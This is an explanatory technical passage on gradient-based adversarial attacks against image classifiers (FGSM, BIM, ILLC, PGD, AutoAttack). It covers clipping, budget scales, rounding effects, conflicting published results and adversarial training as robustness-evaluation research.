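Kurakin and colleagues also tried a one-step method with a random target class. They call a method one-step if it computes only one gradient, so an attack that takes a small random step before its gradient step is still one-step.

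FGSM and Step-LL need one gradient per image, while BIM and ILLC need 5 at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A computer can process many images in parallel, but it must run the steps for each image in order, because each step starts from the result of the last. The competition report describes iterative attacks of around 40 steps as a good compromise between the speed of FGSM and the high success rate of L-BFGS.

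One extra gradient can raise the error rate substantially. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 with 10,000 random test images and a budget of about 16. Step-LL produced error rates of 69.6 per cent (top-1) and 42.7 per cent (top-5). A two-step version of ILLC, with steps half the size of the budget, raised these to 86.3 and 70.2 per cent. Photographs that the network gets wrong without any attack add equally to both methods' error rates.

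The benefit of further steps shrinks quickly. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 to attack an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.7 per cent of clean images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 27.5 per cent. Seven steps of PGD, which is BIM with a random start, reduced it to 1.2 per cent, and twenty steps reduced it to 0.8 per cent.

### Projected gradient descent

In Mądry and colleagues' formula for attack and defence, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the largest loss. FGSM approximates this perturbation in one step by treating the loss as linear, and BIM searches for it over several steps.

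Projected gradient descent takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted region, projects the result back by moving it to the nearest point inside. It is called "descent" because optimisers conventionally minimise, and maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. Under an L∞ budget, the permitted region is a box that limits each pixel value separately, so projection is the same as clipping each value to its own limits.

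Clipping and projection are the same operation when the budget limits each pixel value separately, but they differ under an L2 budget, where projection shrinks the whole change at once. Some later papers still treat them as different operations. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) states that PGD projects the image back into the budget "instead of clipping".

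Textbook PGD steps along the raw gradient. Mądry and colleagues used its sign, as BIM does, because this makes the step size easier to choose. What they changed was the starting point, which is random:

X_0 = X + U(−ε, ε)

U denotes drawing a separate offset for each pixel value, uniformly at random between −ε and ε. The attacker can also restart the search from several random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

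Restarts are useful when the loss has several peaks. The two-pixel example has only one, so BIM ends near it from any starting point. A deep network's loss can have many, and a search that only climbs may stop at a low one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box. But each image's peaks were very similar in height, with no extreme outliers, so one run usually gets close to the highest loss that PGD can find.

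Madry et al. conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. Their argument is empirical, and they acknowledged that their runs could have missed a few isolated higher peaks. Some of the adversarial changes they found pointed against the gradient at the clean image. FGSM cannot produce such a change, because its step always has a positive inner product with that gradient.

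The same paper measures the gain from restarts on an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, with pixel changes limited to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The network's accuracy was 93.2 per cent under one run of 40 steps, 91.8 per cent under one run of 100 steps, 90.4 per cent under twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3 per cent under twenty runs of 100 steps. The last attack needs 2,000 gradients per digit, fifty times as many as the first, and lowers accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness. These results show that extra starting points help, but not how much a single random start improves on starting from the clean image.

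A random start also affects how many steps the attack needs. For BIM, Tramèr and colleagues require a step size α of at least ε/k for k steps, so that a pixel value can move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. After a random start, a value may begin near one edge and have to move up to 2ε to reach the other.

| Attack | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps | Longest possible travel |
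|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM and ILLC, ImageNet (Kurakin and colleagues) | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Two-step ILLC, ImageNet (Tramèr and colleagues) | about 16 | about 8 | 2 | ε |
| PGD, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 of the range | 0.01 of the range | 40 | 1.33ε |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, short version (Mądry and colleagues) | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, long version (Mądry and colleagues) | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |

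Of the three PGD settings in the table, only the long CIFAR-10 version lets every pixel value cross the whole box. Differences between "BIM" and "PGD" results may therefore come from the step size and number of steps as well as the random start.

### Loose names and misprinted formulas

The same algorithm often appears under several names. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues call the name PGD "somewhat confusing", because it already belonged to a more general method and because BIM uses the gradient and projects in the same way. The only difference they recognise between PGD and BIM is the starting point. Papernot and colleagues describe a similar distinction in the CleverHans attack library, where the PGD attack shares many of BIM's settings and adds a switch for the initial random change. Turning this switch off gives BIM.

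| Method | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| BIM | Iterative FGSM, I-FGSM, "iter. basic", iterative gradient sign, FGSM^k, sometimes PGD |
| ILLC | "l.l. class", "iter. l.l.", Iter-LL, ILCM |
| Step-LL | "step l.l.", one-step target class method (OTCM) with the least likely class as target |

The same name can also refer to attacks with different aims. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner write the fast gradient sign formula with a minus sign and a target class, which makes it a one-step targeted attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' original method instead moves the image away from its true class.

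Some printed formulas describe a different algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's formula for the iterative method clips each step instead of the total change. With a step of 1 and a limit of 16, this clipping does nothing, and twenty steps could move a pixel value by 20. Mądry and colleagues' formula for their multi-step attack, PGD, always uses the gradient at the original image. Taken literally, every step would go in the same direction and the attack would end at the FGSM image. They must have recomputed the gradient, since PGD lowered accuracy far more than FGSM did.

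In the 2017 survey by Yuan and colleagues, the formulas for BIM and ILLC have ε in place of the step size α, so each step is as large as the whole budget. The first step then produces the FGSM image (or the Step-LL image, for ILLC). After that, a pixel value at the edge of the budget can only stay there or return to its original value. Except for values near 0 or 255 and gradient entries of exactly zero, each offset is −ε, 0 or ε, so the method cannot make the intermediate changes that give BIM its advantage.

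In the two-pixel example, this version goes to (4, 4), then (4, 0), and keeps alternating between them, so J switches between 1.6 and 4. After five steps the image is at (4, 4), which FGSM reached with one gradient. BIM with α = 1 reaches J = 4.6 in five steps.

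## What does clipping to the perturbation budget do?

The clipping that BIM and ILLC apply after every step keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. For a single pixel value, Kurakin and colleagues write the operation as:

Clip_{X,ε}{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

X is the original value and X′ is the value after the step. The inner max takes the largest of its three numbers, so it raises X′ if X′ is below 0 or below X − ε. The outer min then takes the smallest of its three numbers, so it lowers the result if it is above 255 or above X + ε.

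If a pixel's original value is 250 and the budget is 16, the budget allows values from 234 to 266, but pixel values stop at 255, so the allowed range is 234 to 255. If a step changes the value to 262, max{0, 234, 262} leaves it at 262, and min{255, 266, 262} then lowers it to 255. A value of 230 would be raised to 234, and a value of 240 would stay the same.

### Why clipping is a projection

With a separate limit on each pixel value, clipping gives the same result as PGD's projection to the nearest permitted image. To prove this, write l_i = max(0, X_i − ε) and u_i = min(255, X_i + ε) for the lower and upper limits on pixel value i. The nearest permitted image Z is the one that minimises the squared Euclidean distance to X′:

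Σ_i (Z_i − X′_i)², with l_i ≤ Z_i ≤ u_i for every i

Each term contains only one pixel value, and the limits on that value don't depend on the other pixels, so each term can be minimised separately. If X′_i lies between its limits, setting Z_i = X′_i makes the term zero. If X′_i is above u_i, the nearest permitted value is u_i, and if it is below l_i, the nearest is l_i. The clip formula gives the same result in all three cases.

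The argument fails when the budget limits the changes to the pixel values jointly. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 20 and 4. If each change is limited to 16, clipping gives 16 and 4. If the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to 16, projection shrinks both changes in proportion, to about 15.7 and 3.1.

### When each limit matters

Clipping to the budget matters only if the steps can add up to more than ε. FGSM and Step-LL take one step of size ε, so they cannot exceed it. T steps of size ε/T cannot exceed it either. Dong and colleagues mention this step size as an alternative to clipping and use it in their momentum method. With their settings of ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6.

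Clipping to the budget is unnecessary if the steps are small enough that their total can't exceed it, but then a pixel value must move the same way in every step to reach the limit. With ten steps of 1.6 and a budget of 16, a single step the other way limits the change to 12.8 at most. BIM takes twenty steps of 1, so a pixel value can sometimes move the other way and still reach 16, but clipping is needed because twenty steps in one direction would add up to 20.

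The 0 to 255 limit on pixel values matters for every method. An FGSM step of 16 would turn a value of 250 into 266, which an 8-bit image cannot hold. The usual FGSM formula omits this limit, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that clipping enforces it in practice. This clipping is optional for FGSM in the CleverHans library, according to Papernot and colleagues. Without it, the network may receive inputs that no ordinary image file could contain, and the measured error rate may not apply to real images.

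The derivation of the sign rule still holds with clipping. If the loss is linear, the best choice for each pixel value is still one end of its permitted range, and FGSM followed by clipping moves the value to that end. Some values can change less than others. A value of 255 with a positive gradient entry cannot change, and the black background of an MNIST digit can only become lighter.

### Clipping after every step

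An attacker could also clip only once, after the last step. The result would still be within the budget, but it would often be a different image. Suppose a pixel value starts at 250, and its gradient entry is positive for ten steps of size 1 and negative for the next five. With clipping after every step, the value rises to 255, the maximum for a pixel, stays there for five steps and then falls back to 250. With a single clip at the end, it rises to 260 and falls to 255, which the clip leaves unchanged. The last five steps then only undo an excess that the clip would have removed anyway.

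This example uses the same gradient signs for both versions. In a real attack the gradients would differ too, because the attacker would compute some of them at images outside the permitted region, where the loss may slope differently.

The effect of clipping depends on the budget, the step size and the number of steps. At ε = 16, twenty BIM steps of size 1 can exceed the budget by at most 4, although a value that starts near 0 or 255 can go much further outside the pixel range. Mądry and colleagues' longer CIFAR-10 attack takes twenty steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so an unclipped value could end up 40 away from its starting point. Clipping after every step also keeps each intermediate image within the budget and the pixel range, so the attacker can stop as soon as the network gives a wrong answer.

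### Equal budgets, unequal changes

A budget of 16 limits the change to each pixel value, but the total change to the image can still vary a lot. FGSM moves almost every value by the full 16. BIM and ILLC leave many values well inside the limit because gradient signs change between steps, as they did for one value in the two-pixel example. In their comparison at ε = 32, Kurakin and colleagues note that the iterative methods make finer changes and do not always end on the edge of the permitted region.

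The root-mean-square (RMS) change measures the overall size:

RMS = √( (1/N) · Σ_i δ_i² )

Here N is the number of pixel values and δ_i is the change to value i. The RMS change is the Euclidean length of the change divided by √N, so it doesn't depend on the size of the image. If every value changes by 16, the RMS change is 16.

For comparison, if the changes were spread evenly between −16 and 16, the RMS change would be 16/√3, or about 9.2. If each pixel value instead moved up or down by 1 at random in each of twenty steps, it would be about √20, or 4.5. All three cases fit within the same budget of 16.

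Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured the difference on ImageNet with a budget of 16:

| Attack | Approximate RMS change |
|---|---|
| PGD | 7 |
| PGD with momentum (two versions) | 12 |
| FGSM | close to 16 |

By this measure, the FGSM change is about 130 per cent larger than the PGD change. Momentum makes the change larger because it steadies the direction of the steps, so fewer of them cancel out. Dong and colleagues had already suggested this effect as a possible reason their images fool other networks more often.

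The figure for PGD is only a rough guide to BIM. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack when the loss on the source network reached a set level, and a longer or shorter run could produce a perturbation of a different size. They attribute the small PGD changes to gradients that are very large for a few pixels and small for most. This fits their update formula, which uses the raw gradient. BIM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with a small entry stays near its original value only if that sign keeps changing.

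This difference in size can confound comparisons at equal ε when FGSM does better than BIM, as it can on other networks or after printing. FGSM's direction may be more robust, or FGSM may have changed the image more. The difference doesn't weaken the evidence that BIM fools its own source network more often than FGSM, because BIM does so with a smaller overall change. Chen and colleagues' transfer experiments suggest that size is an important factor, and they recommend reporting both the L∞ and the L2 size of the change.

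By choosing a different budget for each method, an experimenter can match FGSM and PGD on RMS change or on largest change, but not on both, because FGSM moves nearly every value by the same amount and PGD doesn't. For example, FGSM with ε = 7 has about the same RMS change as PGD with ε = 16, but its largest change is less than half as big.

### Which scale is ε on?

A budget means nothing without its scale, because software usually rescales pixel values before passing them to the network. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, list several conventions, including two for the same Inception v3 network. One comes from the software for an attack called ZOO and the other from Keras, a library for building neural networks. With i for the original pixel value, the same budget looks very different from one scale to another:

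| Rescaling | Where it occurs | ε = 16 becomes | ε = 0.3 means, on the 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| i/255 | Values from 0 to 1, common in papers | 0.063 | 76.5 |
| i/255 − 0.5 | Inception v3 in ZOO | 0.063 | 76.5 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | Inception v3 in Keras | 0.125 | 38.25 |
| i − mean | VGG and ResNet networks in Keras | 16 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the pixel values by a constant multiplies the budget by the same constant, while subtracting a constant from them leaves the budget unchanged. A budget of 0.3 is a very visible change if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but too small for an 8-bit file to store if they run from 0 to 255. In their guide to reporting results, Papernot and colleagues give the example "fgsm with eps of 0.3" without a scale, although they also tell users to describe how they prepared the data.

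The limits on the pixel range must use the same scale as the network's input. If the network expects values from −1 to 1 and the attack clips to 0 to 1, every value darker than mid-grey becomes mid-grey. The network may then fail because the dark parts of the picture have lost their detail, and the experimenter could mistake this for a very effective attack.

### Rounding to whole numbers

Attacks usually compute fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers, so saving the image rounds each value by up to 0.5. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, the RMS rounding error is about 0.29, which is small next to the changes of 7 to 16 in the table above. Rounding errors also have no particular relation to the gradient, so their effects on the loss mostly cancel.

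Bu and colleagues tested attack software before and after converting the images back to whole numbers. L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which both look for the smallest change that works, lost far more than FGSM and BIM:

| Attack | Network and images | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 of the range | LeNet-1, 10,000 MNIST digits | 98.61% | 98.58% |
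| BIM | Inception v3, 100 ImageNet photographs | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | Inception v3, the same photographs | 100% | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | Inception v3, the same photographs | 100% | 10% |

FGSM's small loss came from its budget, because 0.3 of the range is 76.5, which is not a whole number. When Bu and colleagues changed the budget to 76, the loss disappeared. BIM lost nothing because it started from whole numbers and took whole-number steps. Bu and colleagues analysed the design of 35 methods, and only BIM, which they grouped with ILLC, worked in whole numbers throughout. Kurakin and colleagues used whole-number pixel values, budgets and steps, so rounding does not bias their comparison of FGSM, BIM and ILLC.

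Rounding pixel values to whole numbers most affects attacks that minimise the change, because they stop just past the boundary between two classes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes moves such an image back to its true class, but makes almost no difference when the change is large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* says that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 of the range, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and Wagner's own changes are much smaller, so they included rounding when they reported their attacks' success, and proposed an extra search over whole-number images to recover attacks that rounding had undone.

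Software settings can make BIM fragile in the same way. By default, Foolbox, another attack library, added a search between the clean image and the BIM image for the point where the network's classification changes. This makes the perturbation smaller but leaves the image close to the decision boundary, with fractional pixel values. When Bu and colleagues ran BIM with this search, converting the pixel values to whole numbers undid 90 per cent of the successful attacks.

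PGD's random start also produces fractional pixel values, even if all its steps are whole numbers. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saved adversarial versions of small images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested them on three networks. After the pixel values were rounded to the nearest whole number, 97.7 to 99.6 per cent of the PGD images still fooled the network, as did 97.2 to 99.9 per cent of the BIM images made with a step size of 0.01. If that step refers to a scale of 0 to 1, it equals 2.55 on the scale of 0 to 255, which would explain why some BIM images stopped fooling the network after rounding here but none did in the earlier test.

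The direction of rounding can matter more than its size. After rounding to the nearest whole number, 24 to 74 per cent of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack still worked, compared with 89 to 94 per cent after dropping the fraction. This is probably because rounding to the nearest number erases every change smaller than 0.5, while dropping the fraction turns a small decrease into a decrease of 1. Zhu and colleagues computed one more gradient and rounded each value up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative. All the BIM and PGD images then fooled all three networks.

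## How often does each method fool the network it was computed on?

When the attacker has the network's weights, ILLC fools it most often and FGSM least often. At a budget of 16, ILLC made an ordinary Inception v3 misclassify more than 99 per cent of photographs, and FGSM about two-thirds. The figures for BIM conflict. Kurakin and colleagues measured an error rate of about 74 per cent, but Dong and colleagues reported that the same method fooled Inception v3 every time.

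### Results on 50,000 photographs

In their July 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues attacked a pretrained Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved the network's top-1 accuracy and cut its top-5 accuracy by about 40 per cent. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128. In the transfer study, Kurakin and colleagues report a top-1 error rate of 63 to 69 per cent for FGSM at budgets from 2 to 32.

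"Adversarial examples in the physical world" attributes the late fall in accuracy to damage to the picture itself. At ε = 128, FGSM shifts pixel values by up to half their range, and people can't recognise the picture either, so errors at that ε tell us little about the network.

The flat stretch before it is consistent with a linear approximation that becomes less reliable with distance. When Dong and colleagues raised the maximum perturbation from 1 to 40, FGSM fooled Inception v3 less often at the larger values, which they attributed to the assumption of linearity.

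The transfer study has exact figures for the other three methods on an ordinary Inception v3. Each cell gives the percentage of validation images that the network still classified correctly, by top-1 and then by top-5 accuracy:

| Method | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 78.4 / 94.0 | 30.8 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 55.6 | 27.2 / 55.1 | 29.5 / 57.2 |
| BIM | 78.3 / 94.1 | 31.4 / 43.1 | 28.1 / 34.8 | 26.4 / 30.2 | 25.9 / 28.8 |
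| ILLC | 78.3 / 94.1 | 23.3 / 49.3 | 5.5 / 18.8 | 1.8 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.4 |

The closest comparable figures for FGSM come from a network that Kurakin and colleagues tested after 90,000 training steps instead of the usual 150,000 or so. Its top-1 accuracy was 76.8 per cent on clean images and 40.7, 39.0, 37.9 and 36.7 per cent on FGSM images at the same four budgets.

With 50,000 images, the standard error of each figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the budget therefore did weaken the Step-LL attack, since the rise in top-1 accuracy from 27.2 to 29.5 per cent is too large to be sampling error.

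BIM lowers top-1 accuracy barely more than a single Step-LL step does, and slightly less at ε = 2 and ε = 4. It lowers top-5 accuracy much further, to 28.8 per cent at ε = 16, compared with 57.2 per cent for Step-LL. BIM keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the network has misclassified the image, which often pushes that class out of the top five. At ε = 2 BIM lowers top-5 accuracy more than ILLC does, but from ε = 4 onwards ILLC lowers it much more.

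The size of the network mattered much less than the method. Two extra blocks of layers raised Inception v3's top-1 accuracy under Step-LL by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of filters in each layer from half to double the usual number. Ordinary networks of an intermediate size kept the largest share of their clean accuracy.

### The BIM plateau

ILLC and BIM take the same number of steps of the same size, but only ILLC brings accuracy close to zero. Raising BIM's budget from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. In the July 2016 experiment, BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 but did not improve further at larger ones.

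At ε = 16, the true class ranked between second and fifth for only 2.9 per cent of BIM images, compared with 15.8 per cent of clean ones. On 1,000 images in the transfer experiment, BIM's error rates on an Inception v3 source network were 78 per cent (top-1) and 76 per cent (top-5), while FGSM's were 65 and 46 per cent. BIM therefore pushes the true class far down the ranking in most images and leaves it first in nearly all the rest. If the attack were merely too weak, the true class should rank just below first in many images.

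Images that survive BIM can still be attacked successfully. At ε = 16, ILLC left only 0.7 per cent of images correctly classified, so for at least 25.2 per cent of the validation set it found a misclassified image within the budget where BIM did not.

Dong and colleagues had no such trouble with BIM. They report these success rates at ε = 16:

| Network | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
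| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

Among other differences, their test used 1,000 images, all of which the networks classified correctly before the attack, whereas Kurakin and colleagues counted every validation image. Correcting for this widens the gap. If the 21.7 per cent of images that Inception v3 misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, BIM fooled it on (78.3 − 25.9) / 78.3, or about 67 per cent, of the images it had originally classified correctly. The same correction puts FGSM at 53 to 60 per cent, which is also below the later paper's 72.3 per cent, but by much less.

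The step settings don't account for the gap either. In their main test, Dong and colleagues took ten steps of 1.6, while the transfer study took twenty steps of 1. In another test they used steps of 1 and increased the number of steps in proportion to the budget, and BIM again soon reached 100 per cent on Inception v3. Bu and colleagues also had 100 per cent success with BIM on Inception v3, using 100 photographs.

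In the transfer study, BIM's top-1 error rate was between 73 and 79 per cent on all four source networks: two copies of Inception v3, a version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. On Inception v4, Kurakin and colleagues measured 73 per cent, while Dong and colleagues measured 99.9 per cent. The difference probably comes from something the transfer study's experiments had in common, such as the attack code, the loss or the way the networks were trained, rather than from a quirk of one trained copy.

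The July 2016 paper reports similar accuracy on small samples. Before printing any pictures, Kurakin and colleagues tested BIM on a separate random set of 102 images for each budget. Top-1 accuracy was 28.4, 12.7, 26.5 and 28.4 per cent at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. Samples of this size have a standard error of about 4 points, so the 12.7 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, but accuracy returned to the usual level at ε = 8 and 16.

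### Possible causes

Kurakin and colleagues give no reason for the plateau, and it remains unexplained. Two hypotheses are worth examining because, under either one, some images would be left almost untouched.

One reason BIM can fail is that its gradient vanishes. The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so it is close to zero when the network is almost certain of the true class. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a computer may then round it to exactly zero, so BIM stops changing the image. This can happen without any gain in robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every classification the same, but if there are two classes and the true class leads by 5, it cuts the probability of the wrong class from 0.7 per cent to about 2 × 10⁻²².

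Croce and Hein showed the effect on another group's CIFAR-10 network. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and 100 steps of PGD barely lowered its accuracy. Once they divided the network's scores by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

FGSM's results count against this explanation for Inception v3. FGSM uses the same gradient as BIM's first step, so it too would leave an image unchanged if every entry of that gradient were zero. If a quarter of the validation images had such gradients, FGSM could not bring accuracy below about 25 per cent, but at ε = 128 it brought accuracy almost to zero.

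The other hypothesis concerns label smoothing, a training technique that stops a network from becoming overconfident. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the true class, the loss asks for slightly less and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. With s for the amount of smoothing and K for the number of classes, the smoothed loss is:

J_s(X, y) = −(1 − s) log p_y − (s/K) Σ_k log p_k

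Its slope with respect to the true class's score z_y is:

∂J_s/∂z_y = p_y − (1 − s + s/K)

With s = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the slope of the smoothed loss changes sign when the true class's probability is 0.9001. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) describes how this reversal limits the network's confidence during training. Suppose an attack starts from an image for which the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95. The slope of the ordinary loss is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so raising the loss lowers the true class's score. The slope of the smoothed loss is about +0.05, so raising the loss tends to raise that score, and BIM would make the network more confident in the right answer.

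This would account for most of the pattern. Images whose true class has a probability above the threshold would keep their correct label at almost any ε, while BIM would push the true class far down the ranking for the rest. ILLC would work normally, because the least likely class starts with a probability near zero, far below the threshold. FGSM could still destroy the picture at a very large ε. The idea is also consistent with the transfer study, where Kurakin and colleagues define J as the loss used to train the network, since Inception v3's default training includes label smoothing.

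However, the documentary evidence is against this hypothesis. In the July 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues define the loss as the negative log-probability of the true class, without smoothing. According to the *attacks module* documentation for the CleverHans attack library, the original BIM paper "used hard labels for this attack; no label smoothing". If the hypothesis is right, the surviving images should be those that the network classified with more than 90 per cent confidence, and the attack should have made it more confident still. Neither paper tests this prediction.

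Label smoothing could also interfere with attacks by changing the trained network, even if the attacker uses the ordinary loss. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives a toy example in which the slope of a smoothed network's score keeps a gradient-based search from finding an adversarial example within the budget. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) attributes gradient masking to the smooth loss surface that this training produces near the training images, which suppresses the gradients that attacks need. Such interference explains the plateau poorly, because ILLC uses gradients from the same network and nearly always succeeds.

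### Sanity checks for an attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, drew up a checklist for tests of this kind. Goodfellow, Mądry and Kurakin were among its authors. Several items compare an attack with itself under easier conditions:

- An iterative attack should do better than a one-step attack.
- A larger budget should produce a higher success rate.
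- At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should not increase success any further. If it does, the attack had not finished.

The budget check follows from the definition of the L∞ limit. Every image within 8 of the original is also within 16 of it, so any image that fools the network at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16. At ε = 128 an attacker can turn any photograph uniformly mid-grey. The network then gives the same answer for every photograph, which is right for about one in 1,000. If an attack's success rate stops rising long before ε = 128, the attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist within the limit.

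BIM narrowly passes the budget check between ε = 2 and ε = 16 but fails it above 48. At ε = 128 it also fails the first check, because FGSM has brought accuracy almost to zero. Carlini and colleagues treat such failures as signs that something is wrong with the attack, so the remaining 26 per cent is not evidence that the network is robust. Step-LL also fails the budget check, between ε = 8 and ε = 16, but for a known reason. It has to use its whole budget, even when a shorter step would work better.

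To find the fault, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image at every step. This would reveal a step size that is too large or a gradient of zero. Detecting a smoothed loss would also require plotting the probability of the true class, because the smoothed loss could climb steadily while the network grew more confident in the right answer.

The transfer study also ran BIM for only 10 steps, which is few by later standards. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8 and a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. They also recommend trying random starting points at least once. The low step count can't be the only problem, though, since ten steps were enough for Dong and colleagues.

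The checklist's items are, by its own account, neither necessary nor sufficient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of a defence called Sabre, includes replies to several of them. One reply is that an iterative attack has to beat a one-step attack only if it stops changing an image once the network gets it wrong. An attack that continues can change the image back into one the network gets right, but keeping the best image found so far solves this problem.

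### AutoAttack and the move to combined tests

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone. Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to illustrate the linearity of networks and never meant it as a strong test. Carlini and colleagues also see little point in running both BIM and PGD, because the two are nearly identical. A better evaluation combines attacks that work in different ways and counts an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. By that standard, the ordinary Inception v3 in the transfer study is at most 0.7 per cent accurate at ε = 16, regardless of what went wrong with BIM.

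Croce and Hein turned this advice into a fixed procedure called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. It contains four attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps, no random restarts |
| APGD with a targeted loss | The same search towards particular wrong classes | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
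| FAB, targeted | White-box search for the smallest change that works | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Black-box search that uses no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) uses momentum and starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving it goes back to the best image found so far.

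The targeted loss addresses the problem of vanishing gradients. Its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is easier to read:

DLR(X, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the loss becomes positive when the network misclassifies the image. Multiplying every score by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so larger scores alone don't protect a network from this attack.

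On 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00 per cent under APGD. It fell to 48.53 per cent when APGD used the DLR loss instead. The full AutoAttack procedure was applied to more than 50 published defences, and for all but two it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 networks, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

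Testing an attack at a single budget can hide a fault in it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against budget instead of reporting one figure at a chosen ε. For attacks with a fixed budget, it finds the smallest ε that works for each image by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. Kurakin and colleagues' plot from ε = 2 to ε = 128 was an early curve of this kind. If they had tested only ε = 16, the results would have shown only that BIM looked a little stronger than FGSM.

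AutoAttack was in routine use by 2024, but Croce and Hein had proposed it only as a minimum test. The defence Sabre was evaluated with five attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, yet *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break it. Because standard attacks can miss such failures, Carlini and colleagues had asked evaluators to also design an attack against the particular defence. Sabre's developers considered that outside the scope of their paper.

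## Why do one-step and iterative attacks disagree about adversarially trained networks?

One-step and iterative attacks disagree because training on one-step images can make a network's gradient misleading without removing the adversarial images around each photograph. A one-step attack computes the gradient only once and fails, while an iterative attack recomputes it after each step and still finds a misclassified image within the allowed perturbation. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on Step-LL images, it correctly classified 73.9 per cent of new Step-LL images at ε = 16, but only 1.5 per cent of ILLC images.

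### Training on one-step images

Adversarial training mixes adversarial images, labelled with their true classes, into the training data. The training program makes new adversarial images at every step because each update changes the network they are meant to fool.

Kurakin and colleagues took 32 photographs at a time, replaced 16 of them with Step-LL versions computed on the current network, and updated the weights on the mixed batch. With m for the batch size, k for the number of adversarial images and λ for their relative weight, the loss was:

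Loss = [ Σ_clean J(X_i, y_i) + λ Σ_adv J(X_i^adv, y_i) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Kurakin and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so the adversarial half of the batch had about 23 per cent of the total weight. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread across the batch. They found it important for each batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. In a separate test, replacing all 32 photographs instead of 16 raised accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16 by only 0.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 1.3 points.

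A network trained with one fixed ε resisted only adversarial images made with that ε. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new ε for each image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so small changes were more common than large ones. They trained the network for about 150,000 steps, using clean photographs for the first 10,000.

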